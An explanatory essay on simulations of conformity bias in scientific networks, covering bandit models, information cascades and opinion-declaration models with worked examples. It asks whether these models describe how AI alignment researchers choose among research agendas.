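# Conformity bias in network models of science, and whether it describes AI alignment research

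## Conformity, and how simulations represent scientists choosing a method

Conformity bias is a preference for doing or saying what one's neighbours do or say, beyond what the evidence recommends. A scientist's neighbours are the colleagues whose work and opinions reach her. If she has this bias, she chooses between two methods by weighing both how likely each is to work and how many of those colleagues use it. Economists and philosophers study the effects on whole communities with network models of science, which are simulations where points represent researchers, links show who learns from whom, and beliefs change over repeated rounds. Using one such model, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) found in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* that conformity bias generally makes a community worse at reaching accurate agreement. Simulations alone cannot show whether something similar happens in AI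 alignment research, where people try to make AI systems pursue the aims that developers and users intend.

### Approval and evidence as reasons to go along

Much later work relies on a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence is an influence to "conform with the positive expectations of another", which means going along with others to gain approval or avoid disapproval, whatever one privately believes. Informational influence is an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", which means going along with others because one takes their choices as a sign of what is true. Deutsch and Gerard give an example of informational influence without social pressure. Someone who judges by eye which of two lines is longer may well change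 her mind if a measuring instrument she believes infallible gives the opposite answer, because she takes the reading as evidence.

Fazelpour and Steel explain in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* that informational influence acts on how people form beliefs, so it usually changes what a person thinks as well as what she does. Normative influence acts later, when she decides what to do, by attaching rewards and penalties to the options. So only normative influence leads people to act against their own opinions. For example, a researcher may think method B is better but use A because she expects her department to sneer at B.

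People rely more on others for information when the task is difficult and the others seem more expert. They conform more to win approval when the group has more power to reward or punish them, and when they care more about its judgment. Both motives operate in real groups, and they are sometimes hard to separate. Fazelpour and Steel describe people who judge members of their own group to be more competent and trustworthy than outsiders, so group membership affects what they accept as evidence.

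A researcher whose colleagues all do something different has some reason to suspect that they know something she does not, so following them is not in itself a bias. Conformity bias is favouring an option because others agree on it, even after giving all the evidence, including their choices, its proper weight.

### Information cascades

People can make the same choice without wanting to conform. In an information cascade, each person rationally follows earlier choices and so stops revealing their own evidence. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s, and Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* explains it with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles. They then announce, in a fixed order, which colour they think is in the majority, after hearing all the earlier answers. Each person earns a reward for a correct answer but nothing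 for agreeing with the others.

Suppose the fourth person draws two blues and a red after hearing three people say "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds. Together with her own draw, that makes either three marbles of each colour or four reds and two blues, so the first announcement is already enough to tip her towards red. The second speaker may have drawn the same marbles as she did and reasoned the same way, so his "red" adds only a little, and the third speaker's adds even less. She says "red", and the people after her reason likewise, even though the bag may be mostly blue. Someone who drew three blues might still break the run early on. Zollman notes that the group would eventually get to the truth if a few people could receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements. Otherwise even a very large group can stay wrong, although its private draws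 taken together would have given the right answer.

An observer who heard only the announcements could not tell this group from a group of anxious conformists. Weatherall and O'Connor likewise note that the two explanations generally produce very similar patterns from different considerations. In the marble game, each player says what she believes after counting the earlier announcements as evidence. The cascade would end if the players showed one another their marbles, whereas people under normative influence could see every marble and still say "red".

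### A network of researchers with two options

In the basic network model, researchers see one another's results as well as one another's choices. The model comes from *Learning from Neighbors*, a 1996 working paper by the economists Bala and Goyal, published in 1998. One of their simulations concerns farmers who try to learn how productive a new crop is. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) brought the model into the philosophy of science, replacing farmers with medical researchers and crops with treatments.

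The researchers face a two-armed bandit problem, a choice between two options whose success rates they can learn only by trying them or watching others try. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a gambler deciding how long to test several machines before settling on the one that has paid best so far. If she settles too early, she may miss the best machine, and if she tests for too long, she wastes money on bad ones. A scientist with a working method and an untried rival is in much the same position.

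In the usual set-up, option A succeeds half the time and option B somewhat more often, say 55% of the time. The researchers don't know these rates. In each round, every researcher picks the option she currently thinks is more successful and tries it a fixed number of times, for example on five patients. She then revises her beliefs about both options using her own results and those of everyone she is linked to.

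In Zollman's 2007 version, everyone knew A's success rate, B could have only one of two rates, and a single probability represented each researcher's belief about B. Later versions, including Weatherall and O'Connor's, allow any success rate between 0 and 1 for both options. A researcher's belief about an option is then a beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly, α is the number of successes she has counted so far and β the number of failures. Her estimate of the success rate is the mean of the curve, α/(α+β). When she learns of n new trials with s successes, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s, which follows from Bayes' theorem for data of this kind.

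A researcher whose belief about B has α = 2 and β = 2 has an estimate of 2/4, or 0.5. If she tries B on five patients and four recover, her α rises to 6, her β to 3, and her estimate to 6/9, about 0.67. But if she also has two neighbours who each tried B on five patients, with two recoveries for one and one for the other, she counts their patients exactly as she counts her own. Then α is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9, β is 2 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 10, and her estimate is 9/19, about 0.47. If her estimate for A is 0.5, she will use A in the next round, even though four of her own five patients recovered with B.

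The ratio of α to β sets a researcher's starting estimate, and their size determines how much new evidence changes it. A researcher who began with α = 20 and β = 20 would also start from an estimate of 0.5, but four recoveries in five would move her only to 24/45, about 0.53. Weatherall and O'Connor draw the starting values at random between 0 and 4, so a little evidence can change their researchers' opinions.

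The simulated researchers learn from their neighbours' results but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices between A and B. They also never try the option they think worse just to learn more about it. Bala and Goyal adopted both rules largely to keep the mathematics tractable. Philosophers have since defended the second as a fair picture of science, arguing that tenure and grants reward present success and that each scientist would rather leave unpromising trials to others. The basic model includes no reward for agreement. Weatherall and O'Connor add conformity by including, in the comparison between A and B, a bonus for matching one's neighbours.

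The network determines who sees whose results, and links carry results in both directions. In a ring, each researcher is linked to two others. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. A wheel is a ring plus a central researcher linked to everyone, and a star is a central researcher linked to people who have no other links. With ten researchers, a star has 9 links, a ring 10, a wheel 18 and a complete network 45. Modellers also use random networks, and networks of two tight clusters joined by a single link. They use these networks to vary how much information circulates and how unequally, while keeping everything else the same, not to map a real field.

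### Wrong consensus without conformity

Researchers who care only about success can still agree on the worse option, because they gather evidence only about options that somebody is still trying. Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The new treatment is in fact better. The two optimists try it, while the two doubters stay with the old treatment, whose success rate everyone already knows. Each optimist happens to get a result that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic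 researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

With beta beliefs, agreement on A may not be permanent. Continued work on A brings everyone's estimate of A close to its true rate of 0.5, while the estimates of B stay where they were when the last person gave B up. The mistake will normally last if all the estimates of B are below 0.5, as 0.47 is in the example above, but anyone whose estimate is above 0.5 will sooner or later go back to B. Weatherall's (2025) lecture slides, *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, accordingly treat agreement on A as permanent in the simple version of the model and unstable in the beta version.

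The error is uncommon at ordinary settings. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten researchers on random networks without conformity, with a 55% success rate for B and five trials a round. In these simulations, 96% of runs ended in agreement on B and 4% in agreement on A, and that 4% is the baseline for judging how much harm conformity does. Weatherall points out that in the simple version of the model, a lone researcher with a random starting belief fails more than half the time, since half of such researchers never try B. A community does better because its members begin with different opinions, so for a while somebody is testing each option.

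Faster sharing can shorten that useful period. In Zollman's simulations, rings found the better option more often than wheels did, and wheels more often than complete networks, though complete networks were much quicker when they succeeded. In a ring, a run of bad results reaches only a couple of neighbours before somebody elsewhere can try again. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015), found that this ranking does not hold under other success rates and community sizes. The trap also depends on the rule that nobody ever tries the option she thinks is worse. According to Weatherall, if researchers occasionally try it, the community always finds B eventually.

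### Alignment research and its agendas

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers have no single agreed method and divide their effort among agendas, each with its own problem, methods and expected route to safer AI. Interpretability researchers, for instance, use a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing, hoping that people could then detect a harmful aim before it shows in behaviour. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways for humans to check work that is too long or difficult for them to judge unaided. In the bandit model, each agenda would be an arm, and a success would be a result that makes AI systems safer. A researcher under normative influence would choose her agenda partly because colleagues, employers or funders approve of it, even though she privately thought another more promising.

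## Simulations in which scientists share data but copy each other's choices

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor add one feature to the basic bandit model. Each researcher gets a bonus for doing what her neighbours did in the last round and a penalty for doing something else. Her neighbours' data affect what she believes, but their choices affect only what she does, so the pressure to conform is purely normative.

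### The price of disagreeing

Suppose that in the last round *a* of a researcher's neighbours chose A and *b* of them chose B. Weatherall and O'Connor define the payoff she expects from A as

u(A) = k(a − b) + α/(α + β)

where α and β describe her belief about A, so the fraction is her estimate of A's success rate. The conformity weight k is the value she puts on one neighbour's agreement, on a scale where a success is worth 1. Each neighbour on A adds k to the payoff of A, and each neighbour on B takes k away. The payoff of B has the same form, with *a* and *b* swapped and her estimate for B in place of her estimate for A.

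Suppose a researcher thinks A works 50% of the time and B 67% of the time. In the last round, three of her four neighbours used A and one used B. If k is 0.05, the payoff of A is 0.05 × (3 − 1) + 0.50 = 0.60, and the payoff of B is 0.05 × (1 − 3) + 0.67 = 0.57. She uses A, though she thinks B is much better, and her neighbours get no data about B from her in that round.

Comparing the two payoffs gives a simple rule. She chooses B only if

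(her estimate for B) − (her estimate for A) > 2k(a − b).

The right-hand side is the threshold her beliefs must exceed for her to switch to B. The factor of 2 arises because each neighbour on A gives her +k if she stays with A and −k if she leaves. Estimates of a success rate lie between 0 and 1, so the left-hand side can't exceed 1. With nine neighbours on A and k = 0.1, the threshold is 1.8, so she stays with A even if she is nearly certain that B always works and A never does. With k = 0.0005, the threshold for the same nine neighbours is only 0.009.

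Weatherall and O'Connor give the most detail on simulations in which A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%. A researcher who has learned the true rates sees a gap of 0.05, and her choice depends on how that gap compares with her barrier.

| Researcher's position | a − b | Barrier at k = 0.0005 | Barrier at k = 0.1 | Knowing the true rates, she uses B if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one neighbour on each option | 0 | 0 | 0 | any value |
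| Three neighbours, two on A | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Ring, both neighbours on A | 2 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.0125 |
| Group of five all linked to one another and all on A, plus one outside neighbour on B | 3 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.008 |
| Complete network of ten, everyone else on A | 9 | 0.009 | 1.8 | 0.003 |

These figures make k = 0.1 a very strong setting, because one colleague's agreement is then worth twice B's advantage over A. A researcher who knows the true rates will use A whenever more of her neighbours use A than B. At k = 0.0005, a colleague's agreement is worth a hundredth of B's advantage, and she would use B even if all nine neighbours used A. Early in a run, the barrier matters less than the table suggests, because some researchers start out thinking that one option is better by 0.3 or 0.5 and will hold out against a few colleagues for a while.

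The simulated researchers assume that everyone will repeat their last choice, so they conform by imitating past behaviour. Weatherall and O'Connor don't allow the conformity parameter k to be negative, so no researcher enjoys being different. Because a bonus based on the number of agreeing neighbours puts more pressure on researchers with many links, they also ran a version in which the bonus depends on the percentage who agree. After rescaling k, they found essentially the same results.

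A researcher's own estimates stay in the formula however large k is. If her neighbours split evenly, the two conformity terms are zero and she uses whichever option she thinks is better. This matters a great deal in some networks.

### Where a community can end up

Without conformity, a community always ends up agreeing on A or B. Weatherall and O'Connor found three other outcomes when researchers also care about matching each other's choices.

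In two of these outcomes, the researchers all make the same choice but privately disagree. Either all of them use B although some think A is better, or all of them use A although some think B is better. An outside observer could not tell either outcome from real agreement. Weatherall and O'Connor compare the case where everyone uses A to that of an eighteenth-century English physician who knew that a smallpox treatment worked but hesitated to perform it in front of colleagues.

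Such a state lasts because nobody tests B. Suppose everyone in a complete network of ten has come to use A, but one member thinks B works 70% of the time. All the new data are about A, so her estimate of A settles near 0.5 while her estimate of B stays at 0.7. In the basic model she would go back to B, and her results would reach everyone and could correct the mistake. With k = 0.1, the conformity payoff favors A by 1.8, which outweighs the 0.2 advantage she believes B has, so she never goes back. Conformity therefore removes the main way a community with varied opinions recovers from an early error.

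But her private opinion may be little more than the random estimate she started with before everyone stopped testing B. Similarly, when everyone uses B, a researcher whose estimate of A stopped changing at 0.6 will keep thinking, wrongly, that her colleagues are all using the worse method. So in these simulations, the disagreement a community hides is sometimes a mistaken minority view, and conformity keeps the people who hold it on the better option.

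The remaining outcome is polarisation, in which connected subgroups keep choosing different options. It requires tight groups, or cliques, with few links between them. Weatherall and O'Connor's clearest example is two fully connected groups with a single link between them. If one group settles on A and the other on B, the member of the A group with the outside link keeps receiving data about B and learns that it is better. But several of her colleagues use A and only one uses B, so she keeps using A. Researchers share only the results of their own trials, so the others in her group never hear what she has learned.

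Even sharing the evidence with everyone may not help. Suppose five scientists who use A are all linked to each other, and each is also linked to one person in a larger population that uses B. They see data on both options every round, and all become nearly certain that A works 50% of the time and B 55%. But each still has four neighbours on A and one on B, so at k = 0.1 the conformity barrier to switching is 0.6, while B's advantage is only 0.05. All five keep using A even though they know B is better. More evidence can't change this, because the only thing they might be wrong about is what the others would do if one of them switched.

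### How often the better option wins

Weatherall and O'Connor ran most of their simulations with communities of ten researchers for 10,000 rounds, though beliefs and choices generally stopped changing well before round 1,000. Sparse networks, such as rings, took longer when the two options had similar success rates, and they left out results where a run might not have settled. They ran 1,024 simulations for every combination of settings, and 10,016 when they used random networks, to sample a range of networks as well as chance outcomes. They varied B's success rate (51%, 55%, 60% or 70%), the number of trials per round (from 1 to 100) and k (from 0 to 20), though raising k beyond 1 made little difference.

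For the random networks, they included each possible link between two researchers with probability one half, and kept only the networks in which a path connected every pair of researchers. Researchers in these networks have four or five neighbours on average. With B at 55%, five trials a round and k = 0.0005, the community ended up using B in 96% of runs and A in 4%, the same as with no conformity. With k = 0.1, it used B in 55% of runs and A in 44%, and it polarised in the remaining 1%.

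In the same simulations, researchers often made the same choice without all believing it was the better one. At k = 0.1, everyone used the same option in 99% of runs, but everyone also believed in that option in only about 16%. In the other 83% or so, at least one researcher used the shared option while privately preferring the alternative. To someone who saw only the researchers' choices, nearly all of these communities would have seemed to agree on which option was better.

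A success rate of 55% is close to chance, and Weatherall and O'Connor give a reason to expect that. Researchers who care only about matching each other start with random beliefs, and so with random choices, then drift towards whichever option gets ahead. Nothing favours B over A, so they should end on B half the time. Researchers who care only about success nearly always find B. Raising k moves a community from caring only about success towards caring only about matching. On networks that can't polarise, the chance of ending on B should therefore never fall below one half, and in their simulations it never did.

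Guessing between two options succeeds half the time, so it is hard to tell whether a community has learned a little or just guessed. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore gave researchers three, four or five options, one with a success rate of 55% and the rest with 50%. With conformity at k = 0.5, communities settled on the best option in 34%, 25% and 19% of runs, compared with the 33%, 25% and 20% expected from picking at random. Without conformity, communities with five options still found the best one more than 88% of the time. So when a strongly conformist community of this kind settles on the best option, it is usually by luck. Weatherall and O'Connor find this troubling because scientists often have more than two hypotheses to choose from.

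The results for k = 0.1 and k = 0.5 describe an extreme case, in which simulated scientists would give up the whole advantage of the better method to please one colleague. Weatherall and O'Connor found that, in nearly all their settings, communities did worse as k rose. How much worse a real community would do depends on how its members weigh approval against results, which can't be learned from a simulation.

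### Who is linked to whom

When conformity is weak, the shape of the network makes little difference. At k = 0.0005, a complete network reaches correct consensus somewhat less often than the others, as in Zollman's simulations. At k = 0.1, the differences are large. The ring ends on B in 87% of runs and the wheel in only 57%. (In 2023, Weatherall and O'Connor replaced the two charts that compare networks, after Keith Dyck noticed an error in them, but these percentages are the same in both versions.)

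Rings do well because researchers at the boundary between the two options feel no pressure either way and see data about both. Suppose five researchers in a row use A and the other five use B. A researcher at the edge of the A stretch has one neighbour on each option, and she eventually learns that B is better and switches. The next researcher is then at the edge, and the process repeats until everyone uses B. This requires only that a stretch of B survive the early rounds. A lone researcher on B between two neighbours on A faces a barrier of 0.4 and will usually switch to A, but two adjacent researchers on B protect each other because each has one neighbour on each option.

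Adding a central researcher removes this advantage. In a wheel of ten, each researcher on the rim has three neighbours: the two beside her and the one at the centre. Where A and B meet on the rim, the two beside her use different options, so the centre breaks the tie. If the centre uses A, a researcher using A at this boundary faces a barrier of 0.2, four times the true gap between the options, so she keeps using A even after learning that B is better. The centre normally follows the majority of its nine neighbours, so if most of the rim starts on A, the centre adopts A too and keeps researchers at the boundaries from switching to B.

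So the most influential person in a wheel is also under the most pressure, and Weatherall and O'Connor point out that this follows from their model's assumption that influence runs both ways along every link. The model leaves out people who influence many others without caring much what they think, such as the princess whose example helped spread smallpox inoculation among the English nobility. A central figure of that kind could do much more good, or much more harm, than the centre of a simulated wheel.

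Everyone in a complete network is under strong pressure to conform, and so is everyone in two cliques joined by a single link. Two such cliques polarise in 25% to 50% of runs once k is large enough. If each clique settled on A or B by its own coin toss, they would differ half the time, matching the top of that range, and both would end on B only a quarter of the time. A single conformist community does better, ending on B about half the time. Polarisation is more common when the options are harder to tell apart and when researchers run few trials per round.

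Two cliques with one link between them are an extreme case, but milder clustering has a similar effect. Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated fifty researchers in small-world networks, which, like many real social networks, have tight local groups and a few long-range links. Polarisation was high, and higher when researchers had fewer links on average, because the sparser networks were more cliquish. In *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, a Behavioral Scientist article adapted from their book *The Misinformation Age*, they cite the philosopher Mike Schneider, who observes that scientists often have closer ties within their own country or ethnic group and argues that such groups can block new ideas if their members care about conformity.

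O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, expect more contact between groups to reduce polarisation if cliques and conformity are the cause. The barrier calculation suggests that a little contact may have no visible effect. In the earlier example, five researchers on A have one outside neighbour each. Through those links, everyone has learned that B is better, but nobody has switched. If one member instead has four outside neighbours on B, they balance her four colleagues on A, so she is free to follow her beliefs and switches. A second member then has three colleagues on A and one on B, so two outside neighbours on B are enough to free her. Each of the remaining three then has two colleagues on A and two on B, and needs no outside links to switch. Six links concentrated on two people can therefore convert a group that five evenly spread links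 left unchanged.

Contact would also fail if the groups had split because they distrusted each other's data. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model without conformity in which researchers treat data as less reliable when the source's beliefs are far from their own. This model produces groups that look much like the polarised cliques, but adding links between them makes no difference because researchers discount what they hear through those links. Someone who sees only that two camps of scientists use different methods therefore can't tell which process divided them, or whether joint workshops or shared projects would bring them together.

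In the conformity model, the same links between scientists carry both data and social pressure. Weatherall and O'Connor think this is realistic for many human relationships, but they note that scientists may read everyone's results while caring only about the opinion of a small in-group. They leave that case to later work. The formula suggests the outcome would be bad, since a researcher in that position could learn the truth quickly from the wider field and still have good reason, in her own terms, not to act on it.

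### When one option is much better

Conformity does less damage when the better option is much better than the alternative. Weatherall and O'Connor found that in complete networks of ten scientists, raising B's success rate from 51% towards 70% makes communities choose B more often and hold more accurate beliefs at the same level of conformity. They found the same trend across their other settings.

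Part of the reason is that misleading results are less common. If B works 55% of the time, five trials will yield two successes or fewer about 41% of the time, which makes B look worse than A. If B works 70% of the time, the figure is about 16%. So fewer researchers are misled in the early rounds, before the community has settled on A or B.

The other part is that a researcher gains more by breaking ranks when B's advantage is larger. In a complete network of ten where everyone else uses A, the barrier is 18k. A researcher who knows the true rates will choose B against all nine colleagues if k is below about 0.0006 when B works 51% of the time, 0.003 at 55%, 0.006 at 60% and 0.011 at 70%. The effect of conformity therefore depends on how large k is compared with the gap between the options, and calling a community "highly conformist" means little without knowing that gap. Even k = 0.0005,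 which is harmless when B works 55% of the time, creates a barrier of 0.009, nearly as large as the gap when B works 51% of the time.

O'Connor and Weatherall illustrate the difference with two beliefs. Social pressure can't sustain the belief that cyanide is safe to drink, because acting on it is so harmful. Whether someone accepts evolution makes almost no practical difference to most people's lives, so their friends and family can easily sway them either way. In their Behavioral Scientist article, they add the example of medieval naturalists who described the Vegetable Lamb of Tartary, a tree whose gourd-like fruit was supposed to contain tiny lambs. The naturalists gained socially from agreeing with other learned men and never suffered for being wrong.

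In the simulations, though, consequences affect a choice only if they fall on the researcher making it. Each researcher weighs her own success against her colleagues' approval. A doctor whose patients die may lose less by using a bad method than by annoying her colleagues, a point the paper makes about the Viennese physicians who rejected hand-washing. The gap between two methods in the model is therefore the difference they make to the researcher, which may be much smaller than the difference they make to the world.

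### When conformity helps

Conformity sometimes speeds up the spread of a good method. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of three researchers in a line, where the one at one end believes in B and the other two believe in A. The middle researcher has one neighbour using each option, so she follows her own beliefs, and she switches to B after seeing enough of the first researcher's results. The researcher at the far end has only the middle one as a neighbour. While the middle researcher uses A, the far one will use B only if she thinks it is better by more than 2k. Once the middle researcher switches, the far one will use B unless she thinks A is better by at least 2k. With k = 0.1, she may adopt B while still believing that A works 15 percentage points more often.

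On rings, this effect can reduce the number of rounds before everyone in a community uses B by 25% or more, with very little change in how often the community gets there. The speedup depends on the good method being the one that is spreading. Because the researchers already see each other's data, they also have less to gain from copying than people in models where everyone hears only opinions.

Complete networks are a more surprising exception. Weatherall and O'Connor tested a version of the model in which every researcher has a small probability of experimenting in each round, which means ignoring her colleagues and using whatever she thinks is better. Researchers with unpopular beliefs can then act on them and produce data that their neighbours will see. Experimenting can also dislodge a stuck group, because if several members of a clique happen to experiment in the same round, the rest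 may follow them in the next round just to match.

At low rates of experimentation, communities still ended in private disagreement and cliques still polarised. At higher rates, both outcomes became less common and beliefs became more accurate. The rate matters so much partly because several scientists may have to experiment in the same round to change what the group does. Suppose ten scientists in a complete network, with k = 0.1, all use A although shared results have convinced them that B is better. If six use B in the same round, all ten will see more colleagues using B than A, and everyone will use B in the next round. If each scientist ignores the others' choices in 5% of rounds, six or more will use B together about once in 360,000 rounds, so this will probably not happen in a run of 10,000 rounds. At 10%, it happens about once in 6,800 rounds, and at 20% about once in 160.

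An accidental shift can also go the other way, from B to A, but Weatherall and O'Connor think this is less likely. Researchers who have been using B usually have accurate beliefs about it, and experimenters act on their beliefs.

In most of the simulated networks and settings, conformity still made communities less successful even when researchers experimented. But in complete networks, high conformity combined with experimentation could improve on no conformity at all. Without conformity, experimentation changes nothing, because researchers already follow their beliefs in every round, and a complete network still sometimes abandons B after an unlucky start. With conformity, most researchers use the same option in most rounds, and the data that would change a dissenter's mind arrive more slowly. The dissenters therefore keep believing in B and test it whenever they experiment, long enough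 for their results to persuade the rest.

Weatherall and O'Connor write that conformity "seems to" help by preserving a variety of beliefs. If they are right, the benefit comes mainly from slowing down a community that shares its data too quickly, rather than from agreement itself. It also depends on dissenters sometimes acting openly on their beliefs. Without this, a highly conformist complete network goes back to choosing little better than at random.

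## Simulations in which scientists hear only each other's opinions

The researchers in Weatherall and O'Connor's model see their neighbours' data. In ordinary life, people often hear only a conclusion, such as a colleague's remark that a method is hopeless, and can't tell how much evidence it is based on or how much the speaker wants to fit in. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, simulate a community in this position. Its members want to know which of two claims is true, for instance which of two candidates is better qualified for office. At each turn, one randomly chosen member receives a private piece of evidence and then publicly declares support for one of the claims.

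The speaker's payoff for declaring a claim x is

U(x) = αP(x) + (1 − α)N(x)

where P(x) is the probability she gives x after seeing her evidence, and N(x) is the share of her neighbours who are declaring x. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on saying what she believes, so her conformity weight is 1 − α. (This α has nothing to do with the α of the beta distributions in the bandit models.) People differ in α, and listeners know only how it varies across the population. A speaker never finds out whether she was right, so the truth affects her payoff only through her own opinion of what is true.

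Links also have a smaller role here than in the bandit model. Everybody hears every declaration, so the network determines only whose agreement a speaker cares about.

### What a declaration reveals

A speaker declares x if its payoff is higher than that of the rival claim, which has probability 1 − P and which a share 1 − N of her neighbours declare. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the condition

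α(2P − 1) + (1 − α)(2N − 1) > 0.

The first term is positive if she thinks x more likely than not, and the second is positive if most of her neighbours declare it. If none of them do, N = 0 and the condition becomes 2αP > 1. If she thinks x is 80% likely, she will then declare it only if her α is above 0.625, and even someone certain of x needs an α above 0.5. If her neighbours are evenly split, the second term is zero and she declares x whenever she thinks it more likely than not, however much she likes to agree. If all of them declare x, she does too if 2α(1 − P) < 1. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Someone who thinks x is only 20% likely will then declare it if her α is below 0.625.

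Listeners can reason back from a declaration to the probability that x is true. In Mohseni and Williams's simulations, the evidence is a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more common if x is true. A listener who has no opinion either way and thinks every value of α equally likely can work out how likely each declaration would be if x were true and if it were false. A speaker whose neighbours all reject x declares it 25% of the time if x is true and about 6% of the time if x is false, so her dissent raises the listener's probability for x from 50% to 81%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

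| Neighbours declaring x | Speaker declares x if | Listener's probability for x moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2αP > 1 | 81% |
| Half | P > 0.5 | 75% |
| All | 2α(1 − P) < 1 | 56% |

Mohseni and Williams prove that a declaration is more informative the larger the share of the speaker's neighbours who oppose it. When the neighbours are evenly split, listeners learn exactly what they would if nobody cared about conforming. Listeners learn more from a lone dissent, because only a speaker with strong evidence and some independence would have resisted the pressure to conform.

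Dissent is rare, though. In the example, a speaker with unanimous neighbours contradicts them only about 15% of the time, and the rest of the time her agreement tells listeners little. On average, her declaration moves a listener's probability by about 10 percentage points, compared with 25 when her neighbours are evenly split. Mohseni and Williams computed such averages for populations ranging from mostly conformist to mostly truth-seeking and for several kinds of evidence. Evenly split neighbours produced the most informative declarations in every case, but they didn't prove this in general.

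All of this requires listeners to know who the speaker's neighbours are, what those neighbours have said and how common conformists are. A listener who took every declaration at face value would become 75% confident after an agreement that justifies only 56%, and a few such agreements would leave her far too confident.

### Why rings do well and stars do badly

Mohseni and Williams ran 10,000 simulations of 100 turns for each combination of network, community size (from 2 to 20 people), starting beliefs and starting declarations. Communities began unanimous for the truth, unanimous against it or evenly divided. The star produced the least accurate beliefs and declarations in every case, and the ring produced the most accurate. Complete networks, random networks and networks in which everyone is linked to half the community fell in between. Without conformity, the network would have made no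 difference, because everyone hears everyone else's declarations whatever the network.

A person on the edge of a star has one neighbour, the centre, so her neighbourhood is always unanimous and she always faces pressure to conform. On a ring, one dissenter gives each of the two people beside her a split neighbourhood, and both can say what they think. In a complete network of ten, one dissenter eases the pressure on all nine others only slightly. Someone who agrees with the dissenter with 80% confidence still needs an α above about 0.56 to say so, compared with 0.625 without a dissenter.

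A lone dissenter makes the next declaration more informative by freeing two people completely from the pressure to conform than by slightly reducing the pressure on nine. Under the table's assumptions, with ten people and one dissenter, the next declaration moves an undecided listener's probability by an average of about 13 percentage points in a ring, 11 in a complete network and 10 in a star. If the ten split five against five, the complete network's figure rises to about 21, while the star's stays near 11. Mohseni and Williams prove that, in large communities, no network is more informative than the complete one when opinion is evenly divided, and none is more informative than the ring when the community is close to consensus. A community that is learning the truth moves towards agreement, so it probably spends more time in conditions that favour the ring.

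Mohseni and Williams conjecture that real communities under pressure to conform would communicate more honestly with fewer links and with less influential people at the centre. Models in which nobody wants to conform support the second half of this conjecture. According to the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), economists have found that communities learn well when everyone plays a similar part in the network, and badly when a few people play too large a part. The case for cutting links is weaker, because doing so would do harm in a field that is already openly divided.

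### Reaching the truth in the long run

Mohseni and Williams prove that, given enough time, the community will come to believe the truth and declare it, whatever its network. The theorem assumes that nobody starts out certain of the wrong answer. It also assumes unbounded evidence, meaning that any confidence short of certainty can be overturned by some possible piece of evidence, however improbable. Finally, it assumes that speakers who care almost only about the truth will turn up from time to time.

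Under these conditions, a declaration always carries some information, however strong the consensus. Suppose x is true, but everyone is declaring against it and the public gives it a probability of 1%. With the evidence and the spread of α used above, a speaker will declare x about once in 200 turns. If x were false, she would do so about once in 60,000. So when someone does declare x, listeners raise their probability for it from 1% to 75%. The average wait of about 200 turns is twice as long as the 100 turns that Mohseni and Williams simulated, which is why the network can matter so much in their simulations even though it doesn't matter in their theorem.

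Such a recovery depends on listeners inferring that only very strong evidence could have made someone speak against everybody. If some people enjoyed being contrary, or listeners suspected that they did, one dissent would count for much less. Mohseni and Williams's model has no contrarians.

Truthful speakers are just as important. If nobody's α is above 0.5, nobody can satisfy 2αP > 1, even with overwhelming evidence. Once such a community is unanimous, it stays unanimous, and nobody learns anything from further declarations. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that each speaker in Mohseni and Williams's model leaves after declaring and is replaced by a random newcomer. A fixed group of ten might contain nobody independent enough to break a false consensus, but an endless supply of newcomers will sooner or later include someone who is.

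### Copying the majority

Conformity does better in an earlier model of opinions, from Zollman's (2010) *Social structure and the effects of conformity*. Each person receives one private signal, which points to the truth with some fixed probability, and states the opinion it suggests. They receive no more evidence, and in every later round they adopt the opinion that most of their neighbours hold.

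Adopting the majority opinion often makes scientists more accurate, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet worked out for juries in 1785. If nine people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. With 25 people, the figure is 85%. So a person who replaces her own opinion with that of a majority of nine gains 13 percentage points in accuracy. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and copying it makes her less accurate.

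The errors need not be wholly independent. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) extends Condorcet's result to people who influence one another through their links, and proves that, under certain conditions, the group's majority is still more accurate than any single voter.

However, Zollman points out in his review *Beliefs and Social Networks* that people who respond to their neighbours in every round count the same original signals several times, and count those of well-connected people most. If everyone is equally reliable, the group's majority is therefore most accurate in networks where all members have the same number of links, such as rings and complete networks. If some people are better informed than others, they should have more links. The star again does badly, because someone on its edge who copies the centre swaps her own signal for one that is no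 better.

Copying can also stop before the group agrees, especially when people have few links. For example, people in a ring might each adopt the majority opinion among themselves and their two neighbours. Any two adjacent people who agree then hold a majority of the three opinions each of them counts, so neither ever changes her mind, and stretches of opposite opinion can persist indefinitely. In the bandit model with conformity, these stretches disappear because the people at the boundary see new data about both options.

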